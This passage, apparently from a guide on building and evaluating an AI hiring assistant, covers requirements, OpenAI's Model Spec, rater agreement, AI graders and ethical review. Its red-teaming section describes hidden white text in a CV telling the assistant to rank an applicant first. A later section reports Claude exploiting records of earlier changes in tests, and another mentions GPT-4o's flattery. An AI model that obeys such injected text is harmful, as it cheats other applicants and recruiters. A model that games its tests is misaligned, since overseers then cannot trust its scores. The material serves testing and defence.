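AI tools also misunderstand needs. In the industrial trial described in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), a tool caught every explicit requirement in the conversations, but 27% of what it listed was wrong. When a speaker ended a sentence with "right?", the tool could interpret a request for confirmation as a request to automate something that was already automatic. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) warns that generated criteria can also leave out an important constraint. Somebody who took part in the conversation should check the list, because anyone who wasn't there can't see that a constraint is missing.

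### Ways to fit outputs to users

Once a team knows what users need, it can fit the outputs to them in several ways, and each needs its own human checks.

The easiest way to build a requirement into the product is to write instructions to the model, known as a system prompt. One participant in Cannavale and colleagues' study estimated that 80% of the work is done at this level, and in many projects the prompt was the main requirements document. The researchers advise teams to keep old versions, review the prompt with stakeholders and track how decisions are reflected in it. Recruiters can help because the prompt is written in ordinary language. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) found that users have strong preferences about what such prompts contain.

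Another way is to supply documents. The software searches a collection for relevant passages, such as the job description for each vacancy, and adds them to the model's input. Someone has to be responsible for that collection, remove outdated material and decide who may see each document. If last year's job description for the Kraków shop is still there, the assistant may rank people for a job that no longer exists. Even a good model can't make up for a wrong document, so testers also need to check that the search finds the right passage.

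Further training uses examples to change the model itself. It suits skills and manners that are easier to show than to describe. Experts have to check the examples, because the model also learns any faults in them. Training on the retailer's past hiring decisions would teach the assistant to favour friends of the staff. Further training can also have unintended effects on other behaviour, so testers should rerun the whole test set afterwards.

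User settings let people choose, for example, how long the product's reasons should be. The team should focus mainly on the defaults, since many users never change them, and on settings that affect other people. A slider for "cultural fit", for example, might please recruiters but do applicants a good deal of harm.

A product with memory keeps information from earlier sessions. Suppose a recruiter, during one busy week, asks for candidates who can start immediately. If the assistant treats this as a lasting preference, it may rank everyone with a notice period lower for months, and she may never find out why. People need to decide what the product may store, let users inspect and delete it, and test how old information affects new outputs.

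Faults are harder to trace in a product that combines these methods. The gap in van der Maden and colleagues' title is that teams collect evaluation results but cannot turn them into improvements, because they cannot tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model is at fault. A sensible approach is to start with instructions, then add one method at a time and test after each.

### Users' wishes within fixed limits

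Tailoring also needs limits, because some users will ask for things that a company should not provide. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public behaviour specification for its GPT models, is a detailed example of how to set them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. Since an update on 29 October 2026, the Spec has been based on five values: faithfulness to what people intend (which OpenAI treats as the foundation), minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people to decide and act for themselves, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those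 constraints.

The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec differ in how easily people can change them. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping someone make a bomb, but the other rules are defaults. A user can change the tone by hinting at a preference, but has to ask explicitly for the model to be less objective. OpenAI described this system in March. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the earlier one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

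OpenAI notes that its Spec covers the model and not the whole product. The hiring assistant's provider could write its own specification in the same form. A recruiter could get shorter reasons by hinting and new ranking criteria by explicit instruction, but she could never get a list that excludes everyone over fifty. The provider would have to state the age rule itself and test it with indirect requests, since a recruiter might ask for "recent graduates" and mean the same thing.

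The October version also covers users who may not want what they ask for. For example, a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. GPT can point this out and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on memory and context. Under the new rules, a one-off request does not become a lasting preference unless the user says so, and preferences the model has inferred never outrank explicit instructions from the same level of authority or above. An agent that pays bills automatically should still ask before paying if the bank details have changed. If a user has told the model that she is pregnant, a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. A team could turn each of these examples into a test.

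Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A product team therefore can't assume that the model will follow a given rule in the document. To measure how closely its models follow the Spec, OpenAI used AI models to help write test prompts with short scoring notes, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt.

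Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't help with difficult cases. A team writing its own examples could easily make the same mistake. If the assistant ranks CVs, an example with a strong applicant who has been out of work for three years is more useful than one with a blank CV, because the team has to decide how much the gap should matter. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) puts more weight on explaining the reasons for the behaviour it describes, which might help where no example fits.

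Smaller companies can use OpenAI's text as a template, since OpenAI has released it for anyone to reuse. They will need to add their own rules on tone, because the October update removed most of the detailed style guidance.

### How tailoring goes wrong

What users say they prefer may not be in their interest. In OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, user ratings favoured flattery. Recruiters might ask for a score out of 100 because it is easy to defend to a hiring manager. But the assistant isn't precise enough to separate an 83 from an 81, and a recruiter who relies on the difference may pass over the better applicant. The researcher can go back six months later and ask whether the people hired have done well, and whether the recruiters would still want the score. The team shouldn't simply overrule the recruiters, though, since it can also be wrong about what is good for them.

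A product team can easily mistake the views of its most vocal users for those of all users. Suppose 40 recruiters try the assistant and send 80 comments, 60 of them from three people in the Dublin office who want shorter reasons. That request makes up 75% of the comments but comes from only 7.5% of the recruiters. Recruiters in Poland who find the reasons hard to follow may stop using the product without commenting at all. The researcher should therefore choose whom to ask, and include people who have given up on the product.

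Translation can change what a requirement or an application means. A Polish *technikum* is an upper-secondary school that combines general education with a trade. If the assistant translates it as "technical college", an Irish recruiter may take it for higher education and rank the applicant too high, or decide she has exaggerated. A fluent translator who knows nothing about hiring could miss this. Having Polish recruiters write some of the examples in Polish is safer than translating the whole set from English.

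Applicants have no part in this process unless somebody invites them. A user researcher could interview a dozen people who recently applied for shop jobs, including some who were unsuccessful, and pay them for their time. They might well say they want a person to look at their application before the company turns them down. The Model Spec's value of care includes attention to the people a model's work affects, but that is too general to guarantee applicants anything, so they need a specific requirement that a tester can check.

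### Five requirements for the hiring assistant

The retailer's request for "a short list of the best candidates" might become these five requirements. The numbers are illustrative.

| Need | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "Best" has an agreed meaning | The assistant ranks applicants only on criteria that the recruiter and hiring manager wrote down before the vacancy opened | For 20 past vacancies, two recruiters separately pick the ten strongest applicants. At least 90% of those whom both pick are in the assistant's first 20 |
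| Recruiters can defend their choices | Each reason for a rank points to a passage in the application | A recruiter checks 200 reasons, and the passage supports at least 196 |
| Language makes no difference | The same application ranks equally in Polish and English | Translators prepare 100 applications in both languages. At least 95 pairs land within five places of each other, and the average gap between the languages is under one place |
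| The list arrives in time | The assistant ranks 300 applications within ten minutes | Testers run it 20 times at busy hours, and it meets the limit every time |
| A person considers every applicant | No rejection goes out until a recruiter has opened the application and recorded a reason based on the written criteria | Testers try to reject applicants by every route, including in bulk, and every attempt fails |

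Without the limit on the average gap, the assistant would pass the language test even if it consistently ranked people four places lower for writing in Polish. If both recruiters in the first test favour people like themselves, the assistant can pass by doing the same, so the ethics reviewers should look at the criteria and at who applies them.

Recruiters would probably not have asked for the fifth requirement, which protects applicants but makes more work for recruiters. If a recruiter needs two minutes for each of 300 applications, it takes her ten hours per vacancy. She can still have her short list by noon, but the rejections will have to wait until later in the week. The software can record that she opened an application but not that she read it, so somebody should check when several applications in a row were each open for only two seconds.

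The retailer may ask to limit the rule to applicants who meet the essential criteria. If 120 of the 300 do, the time needed falls to four hours. But the assistant would then decide alone about the other 180, including anyone whose *technikum* diploma it had misread.

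## Testing quality with people and automated graders

A tester of payroll software can work out the right net pay for a given salary and compare it with the figure the program prints. If the two match, they will keep matching until somebody changes the code. The hiring assistant is harder to test because it may write a different reason for the same rank each time it runs, and several of those reasons may be good. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued". The tester has to measure how often the output is acceptable, and somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable.

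A success rate can also sound better than it is. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing AI systems that carry out tasks, uses the example of a system that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 42% chance of succeeding every time. One success may be enough for a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, but a recruiter needs the assistant to work every time. The provider's requirement that 196 of 200 reasons have support in the application allows an error rate of 2%. If errors fall at random and a short list has 20 applicants with one reason each, the chance that all 20 reasons are supported is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one list in three would contain an unsupported reason.

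Sometimes a tester can check a product without knowing the right answer. Nobody can say whether an applicant should rank 14th or 17th, but the same application should get roughly the same rank in Polish and in English. Comparing related runs like this is called metamorphic testing, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recommends it for AI products whose testers have no answer key. The method misses errors that affect both versions equally, such as when the assistant ranks all shift supervisors too low.

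### From test cases to scores

Most testing before release is offline evaluation, in which testers run the product on a fixed set of prompts without live users. Anthropic suggests starting early, with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures and from checks the team already does by hand. That is enough at first because early changes to a product tend to have large effects, but later testing needs more cases. With 50 cases and a true pass rate of 90%, chance alone can move the score by about eight points in either direction, while with 2,000 cases it moves the score by little more than one. In its developer documentation, Anthropic accordingly recommends many automatically graded cases over a few graded by hand. Extra cases reduce only random error, however, so they don't correct for a grader that consistently scores long answers too high.

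The test set should include cases where each rule applies and cases where it doesn't. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude chatbot, the team included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If engineers had tuned the model only on the first kind, it might have searched for almost everything. For the hiring assistant, the set should include both career gaps that matter and ones that don't.

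Each case also needs a reference solution, a known correct output that passes every check. This shows that the task is possible and the checks work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a check that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After the team fixed the faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%.

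Next, the team writes a scoring guide. A rater might accept one of the assistant's reasons if the cited passage supports it, and reject it if the passage is missing, irrelevant or only evidence of the letter's tone. Each quality should get its own question, because a rater who gives a single mark for accuracy, clarity and fairness will weigh them by her own taste. The guide should also allow the answer "cannot tell". Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict, which is a good standard for the guide too.

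Raters can then practise on perhaps 30 outputs that subject experts have already scored, and talk through their mistakes. After that, two raters should score each output without seeing each other's scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, describes SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts rated in two rounds. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, once they could see one another's first scores. Some of them were probably correcting slips, and some may have deferred to a colleague. A team should therefore measure agreement on the first, independent scores and settle disagreements afterwards. A third, more experienced person can hear both arguments, decide, and add the reason to the guide. If both verdicts are defensible, it is better to mark the output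 as disputed than to force an answer.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither of them reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose two raters score 200 of the assistant's reasons:

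| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 150 | 15 |
| First rater rejects | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. Each of them accepts 165 reasons (82.5%) and rejects 35 (17.5%), which gives the chance agreement:

0.825 × 0.825 + 0.175 × 0.175 ≈ 0.711
kappa = (0.85 − 0.711) ÷ (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48

Researchers usually call a kappa of 0.48 moderate. Most of the 85% agreement comes from reasons that anybody would accept. When one rater rejects a reason, the other also rejects it in only 20 of 35 cases, or 57%. The scoring guide therefore works for good outputs but leaves raters unsure about bad ones, which the test is meant to find. The product's score is also still nearly useless. Its pass rate is 75% if both raters have to accept a reason and 90% if one is enough, and few improvements to the product would change the score by 15 points.

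The team should read the 30 disputed reasons together before it rates anything else. Perhaps 18 of them are true but vague, such as "relevant retail experience". A new rule about vagueness, with two examples, might settle all 18. If the raters then agreed to accept half of those and reject the other half, raw agreement would rise to 94% and kappa to about 0.79. They would have to reach the same agreement on new outputs, since they now remember the old ones. If kappa stays low after several rounds, experts may disagree about the quality being rated, and more training won't help.

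Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so it can mislead on its own. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people judged whether a model's response broke a particular rule, raw agreement between people was 88.9% and kappa was 0.76. Raw agreement was only four points higher than for the assistant's reasons, but kappa was far higher, largely because broken rules made up a bigger share of the sample than bad reasons did. Kappa also becomes unstable when a verdict is rare. *Learning How to Cube* (2026), in which two experts and an AI model sorted 50 reasoning records by type, found kappa values near or below zero for types with at most four examples, even though the raters' counts were close. Testers should report the counts alongside kappa, and add bad outputs to the sample if there are too few to judge.

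### The people who do the rating

Someone who accepted 82.5% of the reasons at random, without reading any, would still agree with a careful colleague about 71% of the time. Some raters do work roughly like this. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. A contractor reads a real user's request, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several answers. Writing the summary first is sensible because it makes the rater think about the request before she sees how fluent the answers are. The guide instructs contractors to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information.

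However, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, also found contractors who had lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating. Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. These anonymous accounts come from a handful of people and don't show how common the behaviour is, but they are reason enough for a company to check for it. A rater who answers at random will have a kappa close to zero. Kappa is much less useful for detecting AI use, because two raters who paste their tasks into the same chatbot will agree very well. If the company then calibrates an automated grader against their ratings, it will mistake agreement between AI models for agreement with people.

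Working conditions probably cause more bad ratings than sabotage does. The trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of those given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid while they waited for work. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, and their survey collected workers' opinions rather than measuring errors. Still, raters who don't have enough time for a task have to skip part of it.

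Expert raters can be badly scheduled too. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about professionals who train AI, follows a former journalist called Katya. She wrote model answers and detailed scoring criteria for Mercor, a company that sells such data to AI developers. She liked the work, but the project stopped after two days. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She feared that this job would vanish too, so she rated conversations until she had to sleep. A rater who is that worried about losing work is unlikely to tell her manager that the guide is unclear.

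According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google's American raters earned $16 to $21 an hour through a contractor, and Google responded to criticism by saying that ratings "help us measure how well our systems are working" but don't directly affect its models. Even if that is true, hurried ratings give Google a wrong measurement. A company can reduce the problem by timing experts on a trial batch before setting a time limit, paying for training and waiting time, and letting raters return tasks outside their field. It can also mix outputs with known verdicts into the queue, perhaps one in twenty, to find raters who have stopped reading.

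### Calibrating an automated grader

Human rating is slow. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on real professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average to compare the work products for one task. At that speed, a thousand comparisons would take one person about half a working year. Companies therefore use automated graders, AI models that score another model's outputs.

Ordinary code can run the provider's tests for speed and for the gap between languages, so those tests don't need an AI grader. Anthropic recommends using code where possible and AI graders where necessary, with people to validate them. For the hiring assistant, an AI grader could judge whether a passage supports a reason, since that requires reading.

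Anthropic advises using a separate grader for each quality and letting each answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. To calibrate a grader, the team takes outputs with settled human verdicts and divides them in two. It uses one half to adjust the grader's instructions. On the other half, it compares the grader's verdicts with the human ones, counting missed faults separately from false alarms. Suppose 10% of 10,000 reasons are bad, and the grader catches 60% of the bad ones but also rejects 2% of the good ones. It will reject 600 bad reasons and 180 good ones, so the dashboard will show a failure rate of 7.8% when the true rate is 10%. Although the grader will be right about 94% of the time overall, it will pass 400 bad reasons.

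Researchers often skip calibrating AI graders against human judgement. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an AI grader explicitly validated it this way. The rate at companies may be higher or lower. A team also has to repeat the calibration when it changes the grader's model or the scoring guide, or when the product starts to produce a different kind of output.

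### How closely graders match people

Automated graders do best when a reader can check the answer against something definite. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the agreed verdicts of two people on 100 short texts. The model matched them on 99% of the texts for sentiment and 97% for topic, but on 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found the same pattern when five AI graders and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. The AI graders reached 88% of the level of agreement between people on answer quality, but 58% and 66% on two more subjective scales.

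Other studies cover work closer to a commercial product. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated how people handled conflict and managed projects in conversation, and found the rating difficult even after several rounds of training. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts rated emotional support from AI models on whether it soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user's view. The measures in the table differ, so figures are comparable only within a row.

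| Task | Study | People with each other | Grader with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the response break a stated rule? | EUDAIMONIA, 180 grader comparisons | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 |
| Which professional work product is better? | GDPval, 220 tasks | 71% | 66% |
| How well did the person handle conflict or a project? | Durable Skills | kappa 0.45 to 0.64 | Similar |
| Does the reply soothe, reframe or endorse? | What Users Cannot See, 60 items | kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 | kappa 0.63 to 0.72, against the experts' average |

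In the row on emotional support, the grader seems to recognise endorsement better than the experts, but *What Users Cannot See* warns against reading its numbers this way, since an average of two experts is steadier than either of them and therefore easier to agree with. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) draws a similar but more general conclusion from earlier studies, that well-prompted graders match or exceed human agreement in subjective fields.

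He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how much of the apparent advantage comes from this unequal comparison. They reanalysed three sets of human ratings: 1,163 code summaries, 400 notes in which programmers describe a change, and 124 pieces of code that students rated for readability. For the most disputed notes, they looked at scores for how well each note explained the reason for a change. GPT-4's agreement with the panel's median was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40. When the researchers instead compared each rater with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. For disputed code summaries, they put a human rater in the grader's place, and that rater appeared to beat the panel by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had.

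He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. All three scored below the fair human baseline in every overall comparison. On how well a note described a change, for example, the models scored between 0.45 and 0.54, while people scored 0.65. But two methods that combine several AI verdicts matched people on readability. This study is the better evidence because it compares people and graders on equal terms, though it covers only software. AI companies have released stronger models since, so a provider should measure the grader it plans to use.

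The result also depends on which people a company asks. Five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 news summaries as SummEval's three experts. Narayanan found that one AI grader's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the rest of the group's, so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with which system wrote the summary, so they didn't help in choosing a system. The two groups also followed different procedures, so the study doesn't show whether expertise made the difference.

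Raters can be consistent and still all measure the wrong thing, and a high kappa doesn't rule this out. If the hiring assistant's provider tells customers that its grader "agrees with humans", the customers should ask which humans it was compared with.

### Retesting, and what a clean result allows

A new sentence in the product's instructions can fix one fault and cause another, so testers rerun the test set after every change. Anthropic separates regression tests, which check that the product can still do what it used to do, from tests of harder tasks. Regression tests should pass nearly every time, while the harder tests should start with a low pass rate. Once the product passes a hard test reliably, the test moves to the regression set.

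A few failures don't prove that a change broke something. If each of 200 cases passes 99% of the time, a full run has a 13% chance of passing every case, even if the product hasn't changed. Testers can run the old and new versions side by side and repeat any cases where the results differ.

For serious faults, testers hope to see no failures at all. Suppose they run 300 independent tests in which the assistant could invent a qualification, and it never does. The rule of three says that after n clean tests, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about 3/n, which here is 1%. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gives the derivation. If the failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^300. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

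(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

If 300 tests turn up no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, but the tests can't show how far below. At a million uses a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To bring that limit down to ten a day, testers would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible only with automated grading. The main worry then becomes the failures the grader misses. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to learn the rule behind these estimates, known as the rule of three, which it takes from "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?", a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

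The rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one CV are closer to one test than to 300. Small samples are also weak evidence. The provider's speed test has only 20 runs, so a product that misses the time limit one time in seven still has almost a 5% chance of passing. The people who decide on release should decide how much remaining risk to accept.

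### Expert testing and red teaming

A fixed test set can find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. In expert testing, experienced people use the product freely and judge how it behaves. A recruiter who spends two days trying the assistant on her own vacancies might notice that its reasons for Polish applicants are accurate but much shorter than for others, which makes those applicants look weaker. Each reason would still pass a test that checks whether the application supports it. Her complaint gives the team a reason to compare word counts across several hundred applications, which would show whether her impression is correct.

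Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to provoke failures. Someone attacking the hiring assistant might add white text to a white page of a CV, telling the assistant to rank the applicant first. Microsoft's reviewers identified the same danger in Copilot Cowork. Another might play a recruiter who keeps rephrasing a request until the assistant breaks its age rule. Software can do part of this work. Anthropic uses AI models to play users in long, hostile conversations with the model under test.

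A useful red-team exercise starts with a list of the harms that matter and gives the attackers the product as customers will have it, with its filters and instructions in place. Attackers keep a full record of each attempt. When one works, they repeat it perhaps 20 times, because an attack that succeeds once in 20 attempts is still serious if an applicant can apply to 20 vacancies. Engineers then repair the fault, and testers add the attack to the regression set with several variations, because engineers may otherwise block only the exact wording that the red team used. Somebody who didn't devise the original attack also tries to get around the repair.

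Red teaming shows a provider that a failure is possible and how to cause it. For a tool that strangers will try to manipulate, this can matter more than the average failure rate, which red teaming can't measure. If attackers succeed in 12 of 60 attempts, that doesn't mean ordinary users will see failures 20% of the time, because attackers choose their inputs to cause trouble. The rule of three also doesn't apply to a week without a successful attack, because the attempts weren't independent or typical, and a more skilled attacker might succeed in an afternoon.

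### How good scores mislead

A test set may not match real use, either from the start or because use has changed. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when this happens. The provider can compare the test set with a sample of real job applications every few months. If 15% of real CVs are photographs but only 2% of the test CVs are, the test set needs more photographed CVs.

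Averages can hide a group for whom the product fails. Suppose the assistant reads 98% of 900 English applications correctly and 70% of 100 Polish ones. The overall score is 95.2%, which would satisfy most managers, but the assistant misreads 30% of the Polish applications. Testers should report results by language, file type and any other group that could plausibly fare worse, with enough cases in each group to give a reliable result.

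An average across criteria causes the same problem when a team assesses its grader. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three AI models voted on whether replies to users with signs of psychosis were safe. Their majority vote matched the human consensus with a kappa of 0.74, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. A combined score is also hard to act on. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who see a combined score move by a few points without knowing why, and who often prefer tests of particular behaviours.

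Automated graders have biases. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that a grader may favour the first answer of a pair, longer answers, fluent text with weak reasoning, or the output of a related model. The remedies include shuffling the order, hiding which model wrote what, controlling length, and repeating or combining judgements. A team can test its own grader in an afternoon by padding 50 good answers with true but useless sentences. If the scores go up, the grader is rewarding length. The team can test for a bias towards confidence by rewriting wrong answers in a more confident tone and checking whether their scores rise. These biases matter most when engineers use the grader's scores to improve the product, because the product's answers will then become wordier and more confident in tone as its score rises.

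Scores also rise because engineers tune the product to the test, even without meaning to cheat. An engineer who sees the same 200 cases every day will adjust the instructions until they pass, and some of her adjustments will help only with those cases. The product can also exploit information left over from earlier attempts. Anthropic's team noticed that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by looking through the record of previous changes. Testers need to start each attempt from a clean copy and read a sample of the full records, including those of successful attempts.

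The usual protection against tuning a product to its test cases is a second set of cases that the engineers never see. If the score on the open set climbs from 85% to 95% while the score on the hidden set rises from 85% to 86%, nearly all the improvement comes from tuning to the open set. The hidden set also becomes less reliable over time, because each time the team picks the version that scores best on it, the product is tuned slightly to those cases. The provider should regularly replace part of the hidden set with recent applications, which also adds job titles and file formats that the old cases lack.

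## Reviewing ethical questions

A hiring assistant may be a bad idea even if it ranks new applications as accurately as familiar ones. Ethical reviewers have to decide the questions that testing and the law leave open: whether the company should build it, who may buy it, what it must never do and who bears the harm when it goes wrong.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that face recognition without any bias could still help an authoritarian state track down dissidents. Greater accuracy would make it more effective for this purpose.

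Measurements don't settle every question about fairness either, because definitions of fairness can contradict one another, as Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) explain in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Suppose 200 people apply in English, 80 of whom meet the essential criteria, and 100 apply in Polish, 20 of whom do. If the assistant picks exactly the qualified people, it picks 40% of those who applied in English and 20% of those who applied in Polish. If it picks 30% of each group instead, the rates are equal, but it leaves out 20 qualified people who applied in English and includes 10 unqualified people who applied in Polish. A tester can report both sets of figures, but she can't determine from them which kind of equality matters more. An ethics reviewer might also ask why the groups differ. Perhaps one of the criteria is an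 Irish food safety certificate, and the retailer should accept the Polish equivalent.

Mistakes also harm applicants more than the retailer. If the assistant overlooks five good applicants, the retailer hardly notices because it still fills the job, but each of the five loses a chance of work and never learns why. If 40 retailers buy the same assistant, all of them may turn down the same good applicant, whereas 40 recruiters would have made different mistakes. No retailer can see this from its own records, so the provider's reviewers have to anticipate it.

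### An impact assessment for the hiring assistant

The product manager can write the first draft of the impact assessment, and an ethics reviewer then challenges it. They should start before the engineers do. (EU law separately requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights.)

A statement of purpose such as "help recruiters find good people faster" mentions only the customer. A better one is "let recruiters draw up a short list by noon, without lowering a qualified applicant's chance of an interview", because reviewers can hold the product to the commitment to applicants. The form's wording matters too. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that research funders tend to ask about public benefit and societal needs, which gives researchers little incentive to mention harm. A company form that opens with a large box for customer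 benefits will probably have the same effect.

In a list of affected people, "applicants" is too broad a group to be much use, because people with foreign diplomas, people returning to work after an illness and people who write badly but would be excellent in a shop could each fare differently. The list should also include recruiters, who may lose practice at judging applications, and people who decide not to apply because they have heard that software will read their letter.

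For each harm, the team rates first how bad it would be for the person affected, including whether it could be undone, and then how likely it is. Rating severity first is safer because a team that has just called a harm unlikely will be tempted to call it mild too. Likelihood should be a number where possible. If the retailer fills 200 vacancies a year and receives 300 applications for each, that makes 60,000 applications, and a harm that affects one application in a thousand will happen 60 times a year.

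The ratings in this table are illustrative:

| Harm | Who bears it | Severity | Likelihood | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreads a diploma and ranks a qualified person too low | Mostly people who studied abroad | High, as they rarely find out | About 1 in 200 applications | Applicants see and correct the facts the assistant has extracted |
| Gaps in employment lower the rank | Parents, carers, people who have been ill | High | Near certain if the assistant learns from past hiring | The provider removes gaps from the ranking criteria |
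| Health details in a letter reach staff who don't need them | The applicant | High, and nobody can undo it | About 1 in 5,000 | Only the recruiter for the vacancy can open letters |
| Recruiters stop judging for themselves | Applicants and recruiters | Medium | Likely within months | Recruiters handle every tenth vacancy without a ranking |
| Some people learn to write for the software | Applicants who don't know the tricks | Low for each, but widespread | Near certain | The retailer publishes the criteria |

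Many companies score severity and likelihood from one to five, multiply the two scores and deal with the highest-scoring harms first. This treats a rare disaster (5 × 1) as equal to a constant small nuisance (1 × 5). It would also put the leak of health details well down the list. A reviewer should therefore look at every severe harm separately, however unlikely it is.

**Alternatives.** At least one alternative should achieve the purpose without a ranking. The software could mark the passages in each application that bear on the written criteria and leave the order to the recruiter. Or the retailer could replace the letter with five short questions, which would need no AI. The team also has to describe the current process. If recruiters now read only the first 60 applications, a somewhat unreliable ranking might treat the other 240 applicants better than that process does.

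Each safeguard needs an owner, a date and a test, or it will not be put into practice. In Bernstein and colleagues' review, described below, researchers name a risk, give the principle they will use to reduce it and explain how the design applies it. In one of their examples, a system that helps students stay in education might learn to concentrate on those who are easiest to keep. The researchers could bring in a specialist in inclusive education and test whether the system also works for the students most at risk. The hiring assistant's reviewers can ask for the same three things.

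The team should write down its conditions for refusal before it has any results, because after six months of work everyone will be looking for a reason to continue. The provider might decide to drop the ranking if nobody can show that the criteria relate to job performance, or if the language gap remains after two attempts to fix it. It might also refuse to sell to a retailer that wants to reject people without anyone reading their applications.

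A good form doesn't help if the engineers think it doesn't apply to them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers who went into a technology organisation expecting to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found a more pressing problem in practitioners' disconnection from these tools and resistance to using them. The study covered only one organisation, though the researchers had heard similar accounts from colleagues elsewhere. For the hiring assistant, spending an hour following one rejected applicant through the software might help more than adding another page of questions.

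### Who does the reviewing

Companies can give ethical review to an ethicist on the product team, to a central office, to a committee of managers or to a board of outsiders. They can also consult the people the product affects. The table gives typical cases, and a company can change most of the entries in the last column.

| Form | Independence | Knowledge of the product | Speed | Power to refuse |
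|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded ethicist | Low, as she works alongside the builders and often for the same manager | High | Hours | Usually none |
| Central office | Moderate | Moderate, and dependent on what teams submit | Days or weeks | Often, within limits that executives set |
| Internal committee | Moderate, though members may have launches of their own | Varies by member | Weeks | Often, if its members are senior |
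| Outside board | High in principle, but the company picks the members | Low | Months | Usually none, but members can resign in public |
| Consultation with affected people | High | High on effects, low on the software | Weeks | None unless the company promises it |

An ethicist embedded in a product team hears about ideas early, when an informal comment can still change them, but she has to keep working with the people she disagrees with. A central office, such as the one behind Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews, can more easily make unpopular decisions. It also sees enough products to notice when a team asks for something another team was refused.

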